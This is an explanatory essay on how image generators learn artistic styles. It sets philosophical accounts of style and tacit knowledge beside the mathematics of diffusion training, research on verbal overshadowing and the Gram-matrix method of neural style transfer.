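# How image generators imitate artistic styles that people cannot fully describe

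## What artistic style is and how an image generator is trained

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, is a model that produces an image from a text prompt, a reference image or both. If a user types "a harbour in the style of Georges Seurat", the model can use small dots of colour to depict a harbour that Seurat never painted. Generators can also imitate contemporary illustrators, whole movements such as cubism, and the look of an animation studio. Nobody gave the model a description of Seurat's style. According to *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), generators learn artistic styles from massive sets of captioned images that developers scrape from the web. What a model can learn from these images depends on what a style is and on what the training rewards.

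### One harbour, two painters

An artistic style is the manner of depiction that recurs across a body of images while the things depicted change. If two painters paint the same harbour on the same morning, their pictures have the same content, which is what they depict, such as the boats, quay and lighthouse. The pictures can still differ in manner. The first painter might use short, thick strokes of barely mixed colour and no outlines, while the second draws a dark contour around every hull and fills it with thin, flat colour. The thick strokes are part of the first painter's style only if they recur in her other work, such as her orchards and portraits. A single canvas is therefore not enough to establish which features belong to her style. If the water in her harbour is orange, she may like orange, or the sun may have been rising.

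Art historians have often meant more by the word "style". In his 1953 essay "Style", Meyer Schapiro described a style as a system of forms with its own quality and expression that shows a viewer the artist's personality and the outlook of a group. On that view, a historian could hope to learn something about the second painter, or the academy that taught him, from the hard contours. Schapiro also admitted that the styles historians work with "resist systematic classification into perfectly distinct groups" (quoted in Elsner 2003, *Style*).

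In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against the usual formula that subject is what a work says and style is how it says it. If one historian writes about a period through its military conflicts and another through its social changes, they say different things, but Goodman counts this as a difference in style just as much as a difference in wording. He reasons that writing about a narrower subject can be a way of writing about a broader one. Battles and the arts are different subjects, for example, but writing about either is a way of writing about the Renaissance.

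The line between subject and style is also blurred in the harbour example. Suppose the first painter always chooses fog and includes dockers at work, while the second paints empty ports in clear weather. Fog and dockers are things depicted, but they are also ways of depicting the life of a port, and anyone who knew the two painters would use them to tell the canvases apart. Not all content is part of style, though. Goodman points out that the military-minded historian can keep his style when he turns to another period, even though what he says is very different. Likewise, the first painter's pictures of another coast would still include fog and dockers, but not the lighthouse.

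For Goodman, a feature of a work must meet two conditions to be part of its style. It must help to place the work with one artist, period, region or school. It must also belong to what the work symbolises, which for him covers what the work says or depicts, what it expresses, and what it exemplifies. A work exemplifies a property when it displays that property as a sample does. A tailor's swatch, for example, is a sample of a cloth's colour and weave, but not of its own size and shape. The artist need not have chosen the feature or even be aware of it. The second condition excludes the label on the back of a canvas, the chemistry of the pigments and the literal signature, although all of these identify a painter very well. Goodman also imagines a novelist who writes an unusual proportion of sentences whose second word begins with a consonant. This pattern would identify the author, but it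 is not part of the novels' style because they do not exemplify it.

He concedes that it is often difficult to determine which properties a work exemplifies. This may be tolerable for critics, who already debate such questions, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to build or test a machine. A program can count consonants, but there is no obvious way to measure exemplification.

Engineers use simpler definitions. Somepalli and colleagues define style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective, and they acknowledge that they are relying on a social construct. When they test their methods on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists, they use the artist as a proxy for style, because the pictures within any one of its 27 genres vary too much. In *LouvreSAE*,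 Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025) instead define style as the component of a model's internal representation that persists across an artist's body of work while the subject matter varies. They add that this definition works only if the reference pictures have diverse subjects.

That last condition matters. If the first painter left only forty pictures of foggy harbours, fog, water and masts would persist across her work as reliably as the thick strokes, and the definition could not exclude them. Goodman could accept the fog as part of her style, but an engineer who wants a giraffe in her style does not want a harbour as well. More varied reference pictures would help, but real bodies of work favour some subjects over others. Panda and colleagues note that impressionist brushwork appears mostly in pictures of landscapes, gardens and parks, and they expect a model that learns from such pictures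 to associate the brushwork with those subjects. Labels for whole periods also mix manner and subject. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) shows a crowded engraving in which both the scene and the black-and-white crosshatching contribute to the label "Northern Renaissance".

Some art historians distrust the whole notion of style. Elsner describes it as a king whom the discipline deposed in the 1970s and 1980s, and the handbook that contains his essay had no entry on style in its first edition, in 1996. Much of his worry is about the conclusions scholars draw from stylistic comparisons. His example is the Arch of Constantine in Rome, dedicated in 315, which combines new reliefs with others carved roughly two centuries earlier. Raphael, in about 1519, and Giorgio Vasari, in 1568, took the crude look of the later carvings as proof that sculpture had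 declined. In 1901, Alois Riegl saw in the same contrast a new kind of artistic perception that led towards the Middle Ages. All three sorted the carvings into the same two groups but drew incompatible histories from them. Elsner also recalls that racist German scholars before the war used style to assign works to ethnic origins.

Even the sorting involves judgement, since somebody has to decide which likenesses matter and which to ignore, such as weight or the kind of stone. Elsner adds that the distinction between form and content does not hold for any actual example, though historians have found it useful. He still thinks abandoning style would be dangerous for art history. The philosopher Berel Lang, quoted by Marjorie Munsterberg, went further and called style "a version of fiction".

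These doubts apply to any experiment that scores a model against style labels. The art historians who worked with Limpijankit and colleagues found that Romanticism and Realism overlap in the WikiArt data and that nobody has drawn a clear line between them, so a model that confuses the two may not be wrong. The doubts are a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the two harbour painters work differently and that a practised viewer could sort their canvases. Goodman judges whether a person has grasped a style by how surely and sensitively they sort the works, and he says people can normally do this without being able to break the style down into component features.

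### Predicting the noise

Training starts from pairs, each consisting of an image and its caption. In diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, a program adds random noise to the image, and a neural network has to estimate that noise from the spoiled image and the caption. The spoiled image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image as a list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is the noise, a list of the same length with entries drawn at random from a bell curve. The step $t$ sets how much noise is added. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the earliest steps, when the image is almost intact, and close to 0 at the last, when almost nothing of it remains. Estimating the noise is the same task as estimating the original image, as a single pixel can show. For a pixel with value 0.8, a noise value of −0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t =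 0.64$, the noisy pixel is √0.64 × 0.8 + √0.36 × (−0.5) = 0.34. A network that estimates the noise as −0.5 can reverse the calculation and recover 0.8. If it estimates −0.2 instead, it gets 0.575.

The training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

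The network is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. It receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step $t$ and the caption $c$, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. For the pixel above, the wrong estimate of −0.2 adds (−0.5 + 0.2)², or 0.09, to that sum. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over image and caption pairs, noise patterns and steps. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss. Stable Diffusion follows the same procedure on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

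To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and gives the network the user's prompt in place of a caption. The network predicts the noise in the image, the program removes a little of it, and these two steps repeat until a clean image remains.

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a prompt or an image. It produces one embedding for each word or fragment of a word. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained the pair so that an image's embedding lies close to the embedding of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The caption influences the picture through a step called cross-attention, which uses the image generator's activations, the numbers it computes internally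 for a given input. For each location in the image, the generator compares the activation there with the embedding of every word and adds a mixture of information, mostly from the words that match best.

Diffusion in this form is no longer the only method. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, use flow matching, in which the program blends image and noise along a straight line, $(1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the direction of that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. Both models also process words and image patches together in shared attention layers, which replace cross-attention. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. Such a model typically treats an image as a sequence of small units and learns to predict each one from the caption and the units before it. Some companies, including Midjourney, have not published the architecture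 of their generators. In the published methods, the network gets a caption and a damaged or unfinished version of a real image, and the loss measures how badly it predicts the rest.

### Where style comes in

No term in any of these losses refers to style. Captions do contain words for styles, but the loss treats "Seurat" the same way as "lighthouse". A generator learns about style in the main training stage only because style helps it predict pixels. Many developers then add a stage that favours images human raters like, which rewards certain looks without describing them.

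The two harbours show why style should help. Under a squared error, the best guess is an average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, weighted by their probability. Suppose the noise has left only a dim upright shape, and the caption reads "harbour at dawn". The shape is probably a mast, but its edge could be a ragged row of dabs or a crisp dark line. The best guess is a blur between the two, which has some error whichever painter made the picture. If the caption also names the painter, a network that has learned what goes with the name can predict one kind of edge and lower its loss. When the noise is lighter, it can do this without a name, because thick strokes in the sky make thick strokes in the water more likely.

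Networks that are not generators offer a rough measure of how much a network learns about style when style is not part of its training objective. Somepalli and colleagues took about 16,000 WikiArt pictures and used the embeddings of several existing networks to find the nearest neighbour of each among 64,000 others. The neighbour would be by the same artist 0.09% of the time by chance, but with the larger of two CLIP models it was by the same artist 59.4% of the time. CLIP was trained on images with captions, which often name artists. But DINO, which was trained on images alone, still reached 46.9%, even though the usual training for networks of its kind includes blurring and colour changes that train them to ignore such differences. Part of both figures must come from content, since a painter of foggy harbours repeats her subject as well as her brushwork, and matching pictures by artist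 does not separate the two.

Learning a regularity in the first painter's work lowers the loss to the extent that it makes her pixels more predictable, whether the regularity is in her strokes, her fog or the signature she puts in the bottom left corner. Goodman would count the strokes and the fog as style but not the signature, and training on pixels and captions does not teach a network to make that distinction.

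## Four ways a style can resist description

Viewers who can easily tell two painters' canvases apart often say they cannot put the difference into words. They may mean any of four things. A style is unnamed if no word exists for it. It is tacit if the people skilled in it cannot say what they do. It is underdetermined if every available description of it is true but also fits other styles. And it is unreadable if an exact specification exists but no person can interpret it. Many styles meet several of these conditions, so the four claims are easy to confuse. But each can also hold alone, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

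### Styles without names and skills without rules

A style may have no name. Suppose that six minor painters in one port all put a band of lilac under the horizon, and no historian has ever grouped them. Lacking a name is the mildest of the obstacles, because an unnamed style can be very easy to describe. If somebody paints only horizontal blue stripes, each two centimetres wide and two centimetres apart on bare canvas, a stranger could add a picture to the series after reading one sentence. Styles also tend to be named late. The critic Louis Leroy took the word "impressionists" from the title of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* in a mocking review of 1874, when the painters had already been working in that manner for several years.

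Whether a style is tacit depends on the person. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize a face among a million without being able to say how. In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of a skill, riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to tell anyone how he kept his balance.

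Physics can supply the missing rule for the bicycle. A rider who leans at an angle $\theta$ while travelling at speed $v$ stays up by steering along a curve of radius $r$, where

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve with four times the radius. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and observed that cyclists do not know it and could not ride by it if they did. So a skill can be tacit for everyone who has it even though somebody else can state exactly what they do.

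Similarly, the harbour painter with the thick strokes may always leave a very thin gap of canvas between neighbouring dabs without noticing. A restorer who measures the gap can describe the habit in one line, and a student can follow that line as an instruction. If critics have also named the habit, the style resists description only in that it is tacit for the painter.

Polanyi admitted that it is hard to say exactly what his remark means. The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) proposes starting with a negative definition, in which the tacit is whatever a person cannot tell, in some suitable sense of "tell". The choice of sense matters a great deal for painters. A teacher who loads a brush and makes the stroke in front of a class has told them how to do it if a demonstration counts as telling, but she may have told them very little if only sentences count.

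In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that a skilled person must consult a rule before applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting one well required first consulting another, they would need yet another rule for that, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that at least some intelligent action involves no prior consultation. His example is a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot cite the principles he uses. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2001 that knowing how to do something is still a kind of knowing that something is the case, because the skilled person knows that a particular way of doing the thing is a way to do it. Their objection does little to make style easier to write down, because they allow that the person may grasp this fact in a practical manner. A painter could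 know while painting that *this* is the way to lay on the paint, and still be unable to describe it to a pupil who is not there to watch.

### Descriptions that fit too much

The description "short, thick strokes of barely mixed colour, no outlines" fits the first harbour painter, but it also fits Monet and several hundred of his admirers. Someone who has only this description cannot tell which painter's style it refers to.

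The style of the ancient Greek painter Apelles is hard to describe almost entirely because the evidence is lost. It has a name, "the manner of Apelles", and it was probably not tacit, or at least not wholly, since Pliny the Elder reports that Apelles wrote books on the principles of his art. But neither the books nor any of his paintings survive. We have remarks such as Pliny's that Apelles used only four colours, coated his pictures with a thin dark varnish, and was unequalled in grace, but many different styles would fit that description.

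Sounds raise the same difficulty. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc, how people use the word "game" and how a clarinet sounds. It would be strange to know the height and be unable to say it, but a listener can know the sound of a clarinet well and have no better words for it than "reedy" and "woody", which also fit other instruments. Wittgenstein suggests that anyone surprised by this is probably thinking of cases like the height of a mountain.

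In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can confirm the first kind, such as that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Confirming the second kind, such as that the painting is delicate, serene or lacking in balance, also takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a set of preferences. He agrees that ordinary features, such as a vase's pale colour and curve, make it delicate, but he claims that no list of such features, however long, guarantees that it is delicate.

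Sibley contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". "Intelligent" has no fixed definition, but once somebody has enough traits such as learning quickly, weighing evidence well and solving hard problems, nobody who understands the word can deny that it applies. No comparable set of features guarantees that the vase is delicate. It can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled and still be insipid, because pallor, slimness and the absence of sharp contrast are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. Sibley also gives the example of a failed painting in the manner of Degas. In its lines, colours and technique, it may resemble a successful Degas more closely than either resembles a successful Fragonard, yet it lacks their grace.

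Sibley allows that a description can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting that consists of two bars of very pale blue and grey on pale fawn cannot be garish. He also notes that one aesthetic word may sometimes be enough for another to apply, as when a dictionary defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity". *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later defence of his thesis, therefore restricts it to the claim that no descriptive or interpretative properties are enough for an aesthetic term to apply.

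Sibley's thesis is about words like "delicate", and it applies to style only if qualities such as grace are part of a style. If style is only visible manner, the failed Degas may be in Degas's style and simply be a bad picture. If the grace is part of the style, as most critics would say, a description in neutral terms leaves it out, while "graceful" includes it but also fits Fragonard. Writers on art usually combine neutral terms with words like "graceful" for this reason. The combination rules out more of the other styles than either kind of word does alone, though Sibley's argument doesn't show that it ever rules out all of them.

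### Exact specifications nobody can read

Goodman gave a different reason why words cannot fully describe pictures. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he calls a system of symbols dense if between any two of its symbols there is always a third. The heights of the liquid in a thermometer without markings form a dense system. The alphabet does not, because a badly written "a" is either still an "a" or some other letter, never something in between. Pictures are dense, and many of their properties matter at once. Goodman imagines a jagged black line that could be an electrocardiogram or part of a Hokusai drawing of Mount Fuji. Only the positions of the line's points matter in the electrocardiogram, but its thickness, shade and contrast with the paper also matter in the drawing. Any finite list of thicknesses will put some lines of different thickness in the same category.

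Density does not prevent anyone from specifying a picture exactly, because the eye also has limits and a description only needs to be finer than the eye can detect. But such a specification is useless to a reader. A digital scan of a painting at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is a list of three million whole numbers, from which a computer can rebuild the image exactly. Printed at a thousand numbers to the page, the list would fill 3,000 pages, and a person who read them all would not learn whether the brushwork was nervous.

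A scan specifies one picture, but a style also covers pictures nobody has painted yet. An image generator can store numbers that make it produce the same style across many subjects, and those numbers specify the style to the extent that the output is consistent. The numbers can be unreadable even when the style is trivial. A painter of blue stripes could describe his style in a sentence, yet the numbers a generator uses to imitate it would mean nothing to him. So one can't infer from unreadable numbers that a style can't be described.

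Whether a person can read a specification also depends on training. Most people cannot tell how a symphony sounds from its score, but a good conductor can to a large extent. A specification that nobody can read now may therefore become readable once somebody learns how to read it or builds a way to translate it.

### The argument from too few words

The usual argument that styles escape description has two premises:

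1. People can tell apart more styles than they have words for.
2. A description of a style is adequate only if it singles that style out.

The conclusion is that ordinary description falls short.

Something like the first premise is very plausible for perception in general. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay counted eleven basic colour terms in English, but people can distinguish enormously more colours than that when they see them side by side. Levinson and Majid (2014), writing on experiences that resist language, mention philosophers who hold that people can perceive finer differences than their concepts capture. For styles, the premise has to be about descriptive words, because any known artist's name can serve as a word for their style. A name labels a style without describing it, so someone who has never seen a Seurat learns nothing about dots from hearing "Seurat".

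Even if there are too few single words to name every style, that doesn't show that the unnamed styles can't be described, because words can be combined. Eleven independent yes-or-no terms, such as "outlined" and "thickly painted", yield $2^{11}$, or 2,048, different descriptions, more than enough to give each of WikiArt's 1,119 artists a different one. Twenty terms would yield over a million.

The argument needs a stronger first premise to reach its conclusion, namely that some styles people can tell apart satisfy exactly the same readable descriptions. Two painters would meet this condition if viewers could reliably sort their canvases, but every sentence those viewers could understand and apply consistently was true of both or false of both. Sibley's failed and successful Degas suggest what such a pair might look like, but the readable word "graceful" distinguishes them. Whether real pairs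 of artists meet the condition is an empirical question, and experiments that pass styles through captions come closer to testing it than philosophical examples do.

Diana Raffman offered a mechanism that could make the stronger premise true. *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993) draws on music theory and studies of musical cognition to argue that some of what listeners know cannot be put into words (see London's 1994 review). Listeners sort pitches into the steps of a scale and are good at remembering which step they heard. They can also hear differences within a step. For example, two notes a quarter-tone apart may count as the same step, with one slightly sharp. Listeners are much worse at recalling these finer differences, which Raffman calls nuances. She argues that this is because memory has categories for the steps but none for the nuances. People can use a name consistently only if they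 can recognise the thing when they meet it again, so they cannot name a nuance that they forget within moments.

The counterpart in painting would be two greys that a viewer can distinguish side by side but could not tell apart on different days. There are surely many such pairs, but it is less clear that they matter to style. A viewer who recognises a style in a new picture has remembered something from earlier ones, and it cannot be a grey that he is unable to identify again, at least not on its own. He could instead be remembering a relation, such as how far the greys in the water differ from the greys in the sky. He may well have no word for that relation, but Raffman's argument does not show that a word is impossible, because the viewer's memory does have a category for it.

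The second premise also doesn't specify how many alternatives the description has to rule out. If there are only two painters to tell apart, "the one with the outlines" is adequate. Wittgenstein gives the example of someone who points and says "Stand roughly there", an instruction that works without a sharp boundary. He denies that people who use the word "game" without a definition are ignorant of where its boundary lies, because nobody has drawn one. Many style labels also lack a sharp boundary. Romanticism overlaps with Realism, so a vague description of it may be faithful, and it is too much to require that the description pick out all and only the Romantic pictures.

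A description can single out a style without being enough to imitate it. "The manner of the painter who lived at 14 Quay Street" may apply to exactly one style, but it includes nothing about how the pictures look. To reproduce a style from a description alone, an imitator needs one that distinguishes the style from others by its visible features.

### Longer descriptions, new words, examples and experts

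Describing a style at greater length helps up to a point. "Thick strokes" fits thousands of painters, and "thick strokes, laid diagonally in the sky and level in the water, with no black anywhere" fits far fewer. But Sibley denies that length alone could ever guarantee an aesthetic quality. He insists that the quality depends on the particular combination of features, and that a slight change may destroy the effect. The same pale colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another, so he attributes the difficulty neither to a lack of vocabulary nor to sheer complexity. A critic could describe the combination and then each possible change to it, but the description would eventually grow into the 3,000 pages of numbers.

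People can also invent a word for a style that has no name. "Impressionist" was very useful to people who had been to the exhibition, but it didn't help anyone else until they saw some pictures or heard a description in older words. Developers have given image generators invented words too, and these get their meaning from the example images they were fitted to. Sibley imagines an extreme case where critics have a separate name, or even a physical sample, for every shade, curve and mottling. He thinks they still couldn't state conditions for "delicate", because they would have no rule that leads from the parts to the quality.

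Examples seem to work better. A curator asked about the thick-stroke painter's style can put five of her canvases on a wall. Wittgenstein argues that this kind of explanation is not second best. People who explain what a game is by giving examples, he writes, intend the listener to go on from the examples in a certain way. They are not hinting at a common feature they can't express, and a general definition could be misunderstood too. In his view, the examples and comparisons a person could give may completely express their knowledge of what a game is. In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell makes a related argument against the claim that perception makes finer distinctions than concepts can. He points out that a speaker who has the sample in view can say "that shade", which is exactly as specific as the shade they see.

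Examples can be ambiguous too. Wittgenstein asks what shape a sample of green should be. If it is rectangular, a pupil might take it for a sample of green rectangles. The five canvases could be samples of thick strokes, of fog or of the 1880s, and a viewer cannot tell which from the pictures alone. People settle it by talking, choosing contrasting examples and correcting one another. An explanation that relies on "like these" also does not fully describe the style in words, since a reader who has only the text cannot use it.

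Sibley's account of critics falls between these positions. Critics, he says, point to flecks of colour, name the quality outright, try metaphors, ask how the picture would look with a lighter yellow, repeat themselves and wave their arms. This often helps people see what they had missed, but only when the picture is in front of them. "Notice how nervous the drawing is" directs the attention of someone looking at the drawing, but someone who only heard the remark over the telephone could imagine thousands of drawings that fit it.

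Experts have tried to do without the gestures. Heinrich Wölfflin, in *Principles of Art History* (1915), proposed five pairs of terms to separate the art of the sixteenth century from that of the seventeenth:

- linear or painterly, according to whether firm contours or masses of light and shade carry the forms
- plane or recession, for depth arranged in parallel layers or along diagonals
- closed or open form, for compositions that rest within the frame or seem to run past it
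- multiplicity or unity, for parts that keep their independence or merge into one effect
- absolute or relative clarity, for objects that the painter shows completely or leaves partly obscure

The painter of dark contours is linear, and his colleague with the thick strokes is painterly. A trained student can also apply these technical terms to buildings and statues, and they can capture differences that ordinary talk misses. But they are a coarse way to single out individual styles. Five two-way choices give 32 descriptions, so each would cover an average of about 35 WikiArt artists. Five grades on each scale would give 3,125 descriptions, but only if viewers agreed on the grades and the scales varied independently. Wölfflin did not think the scales were independent. He saw the five changes as aspects of one development in how people represented the world, so a painterly picture is likely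 to be open and unified too.

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian connoisseur trained in medicine, argued in the 1870s that painters can be identified most reliably by details they paint out of habit, such as earlobes and fingernails, because copyists concentrate on the striking parts of a picture and pay little attention to these. He attributed a *Venus* in Dresden to Giorgione, though the gallery had catalogued it as a copy after Titian, and later scholars largely accepted his attribution. His method is a counterexample to the claim that no describable feature ever singles out a painter, and it shows that an observer can turn a painter's tacit habit into an explicit rule.

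Morelli's success was limited partly because he still relied heavily on samples, printing drawings of the ears and hands typical of each master. The ears can also identify a Botticelli without conveying much about what one looks like. Somebody could paint perfect Botticelli ears on figures that otherwise looked nothing like his. Sibley describes a man without taste who works out rules for what other people call delicate and is often right. According to Sibley, this man guesses that an object is delicate but doesn't see that it is. Someone who knows only the ears may attribute pictures better than people who love them, but he is in much the same position as Sibley's man when it comes to the style.

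### Whether describing spoils recognition

If people recognise styles by something other than the features they can name, trying to describe a style might make it harder to recognise. Psychologists have tested this idea with faces and wines. In experiments that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated writing task, by 25 percentage points in one study and 22 in another. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

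The samples were small, and later studies tended to find smaller effects. In a *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated both studies in many laboratories, each of which fixed its plan before collecting data. Participants watched the original 44-second video. Half then spent five minutes describing the robber, while the others listed countries and capitals. Everybody also did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing a line-up of eight faces that included the robber's. Because of an error in the protocol, the first round put the crossword after the description. Across 31 laboratories, those who had described the robber identified him 4.0 percentage points less often than the others (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In a second round, 22 of the laboratories put the crossword first, so that people described the robber immediately before the line-up. The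 gap rose to 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and the describers did worse in every laboratory.

The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. Changing the order altered both the wait before the description and the wait after it, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear what the description changed. When describers made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say that the robber was not there. They may have remembered his face less well, or they may have become more cautious about choosing anyone. Because every line-up contained the robber, Alogna and colleagues could not decide between these explanations.

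The wine experiment bears more directly on expert vocabulary. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) recruited 107 adults: 39 who seldom drank red wine, 43 who drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 experts. Each tasted a red wine from an opaque cup, then spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. They then tried to identify the wine among four by rating each from 1 to 7. The score was the rating of the correct wine minus the average rating of the other three.

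Untrained regular drinkers who described the wine scored lower than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant, and the reported test value implies a gap of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation if the two groups were about equal in size. Describing the wine hardly changed the experts' scores and raised the novices' slightly, though not significantly. Melcher and Schooler's explanation is that describing a wine makes people rely more on what they can say than on what they can taste. This does no harm if the two abilities match, as they do in experts, who have both, and in novices, who have neither, but the regular drinkers could taste more than they could put into words. Consistent with this, scores correlated with results on a short wine quiz among people who described the wine, and with how often they drank wine among those who did not.

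This pattern rests on only about 20 people in each half of the crucial group, and it appeared only on the first of two trials. On the second, the regular drinkers who described the wine improved by 2.8 points and the effect disappeared. The British Psychological Society reports that when Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tried to replicate the finding with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers, describing the wines seemed if anything to help. Another experiment casts doubt on how much experts' words contribute to their memory. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) compared 24 experts with 24 novices. The experts remembered wines better and were better at naming smells, but how well an expert named smells was unrelated to how well they remembered them.

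These results support a modest version of the claim that styles are tacit. People can recognise things in ways their own descriptions do not capture, and relying on those descriptions can make them worse at it. Melcher and Schooler suggest that faces are vulnerable because people recognise them partly by the relations between features, which are harder to describe than the features themselves. Much of a painter's style probably lies in such relations too. But the people in these studies had to remember a single face or wine, whereas people recognise a style in pictures they have never seen, often with examples in front of them. A closer test would show people ten harbour scenes by one painter, ask half of them to describe her style, and then have everyone pick out her orchard scenes from a mixed group. Even if the describers did worse, that would only show that their own descriptions had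 misled them. Someone with a better vocabulary, or who measured the paintings, might still be able to describe her style.

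## How a style can be captured in statistics without words

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) presents the first clear case of a style specified exactly without a readable description. Its method repainted a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the styles of Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky, using one painting by each. Newer methods have since replaced this technique, which became known as neural style transfer. But its formulas are short enough to work through by hand, and one of its measurements is still used to score newer methods.

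### The Gram matrix

The technique uses VGG-19, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. VGG-19 is a convolutional network, so each layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter's responses form a feature channel, which is roughly a map of where the pattern that filter detects occurs. Filters in later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns.

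Gatys and colleagues used the activations of one fairly late layer to represent content. If $F_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $j$ for the new picture, and $P_{ij}$ is the same for the photograph, the content loss is

$$L_{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)^2$$

This loss is small only if the same features occur in the same places. For style they discarded the places. The Gram matrix of a layer is a table that records how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image:

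$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. The first channel responds to thick strokes and the second to orange, although channels in a real network seldom match a single word this well. For one of the harbour paintings, the activations are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 2). Multiplying the two channels' activations at each position and adding the products gives 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The same calculation pairs each channel with itself, giving 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6 for the first and 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for the second. The 4 measures how much thick strokes and orange coincide.

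Shuffling the positions doesn't change the entries. If the third and fourth positions move to the front, the channels become (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 1), but the entries are still 6, 4 and 6 because the sums contain the same terms in a different order.

### From noise to a picture

The style loss compares the new picture's Gram matrix $G$ with the painting's, $A$. For a layer $l$ with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, it is

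$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

If the new picture's activations are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), its Gram entries are 2, 0 and 2, because both features are present but never in the same place. Each of the four cells in the table is off by 4, so the squared differences add up to 64, and dividing by 4 × 2² × 4² = 256 gives a loss of 0.25.

The whole procedure has four steps:

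1. The program passes the painting through VGG-19 and stores the Gram matrices of five layers.
2. It passes the photograph through the same network and stores the activations of the content layer.
3. It creates an image of random noise and computes the total loss $\alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$, where $L_{style}$ is the average of $E_l$ over the five layers.
4. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this step, typically hundreds of times.

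This procedure changes the pixels of a single picture and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training an image generator changes the weights to suit millions of pictures. Usually no image satisfies both losses perfectly, so the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set a compromise. For the Tübingen pictures, Gatys and colleagues made $\beta$ a thousand or ten thousand times larger than $\alpha$. When they emphasised style too heavily, they got a texture made from the painting that showed hardly any of the photograph.

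### How long the specification is

The five layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. A Gram matrix for $N$ channels has $N(N+1)/2$ distinct entries, because the order of the channels in a pair does not matter. The layers therefore contribute 2,080, 8,256, 32,896, 131,328 and 131,328 numbers, or 305,888 in total. These numbers are unreadable in the sense of the previous section. A reader can interpret an entry of 4 if they know that the two channels respond to thick strokes and orange, but nobody has such descriptions for hundreds of channels and their pairings.

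The list is also longer than some of the pictures it describes. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains only 196,608 values. Most of the list is redundant, at least for textures such as gravel or foliage. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) had already used Gram matrices to generate new samples of a texture from one example. Their largest version matched about 852,000 numbers. They cut this to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality, and to about 10,000 with little effect on how the textures looked. Even 1,024 numbers, just the average activations of the channels, produced textures they called interesting.

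The specification is exact in that a program can measure how much any image differs from it. But it captures only the look of one painting, as measured by one network, and one painting is not enough to establish a painter's style.

### Why a network trained on photographs can measure brushwork

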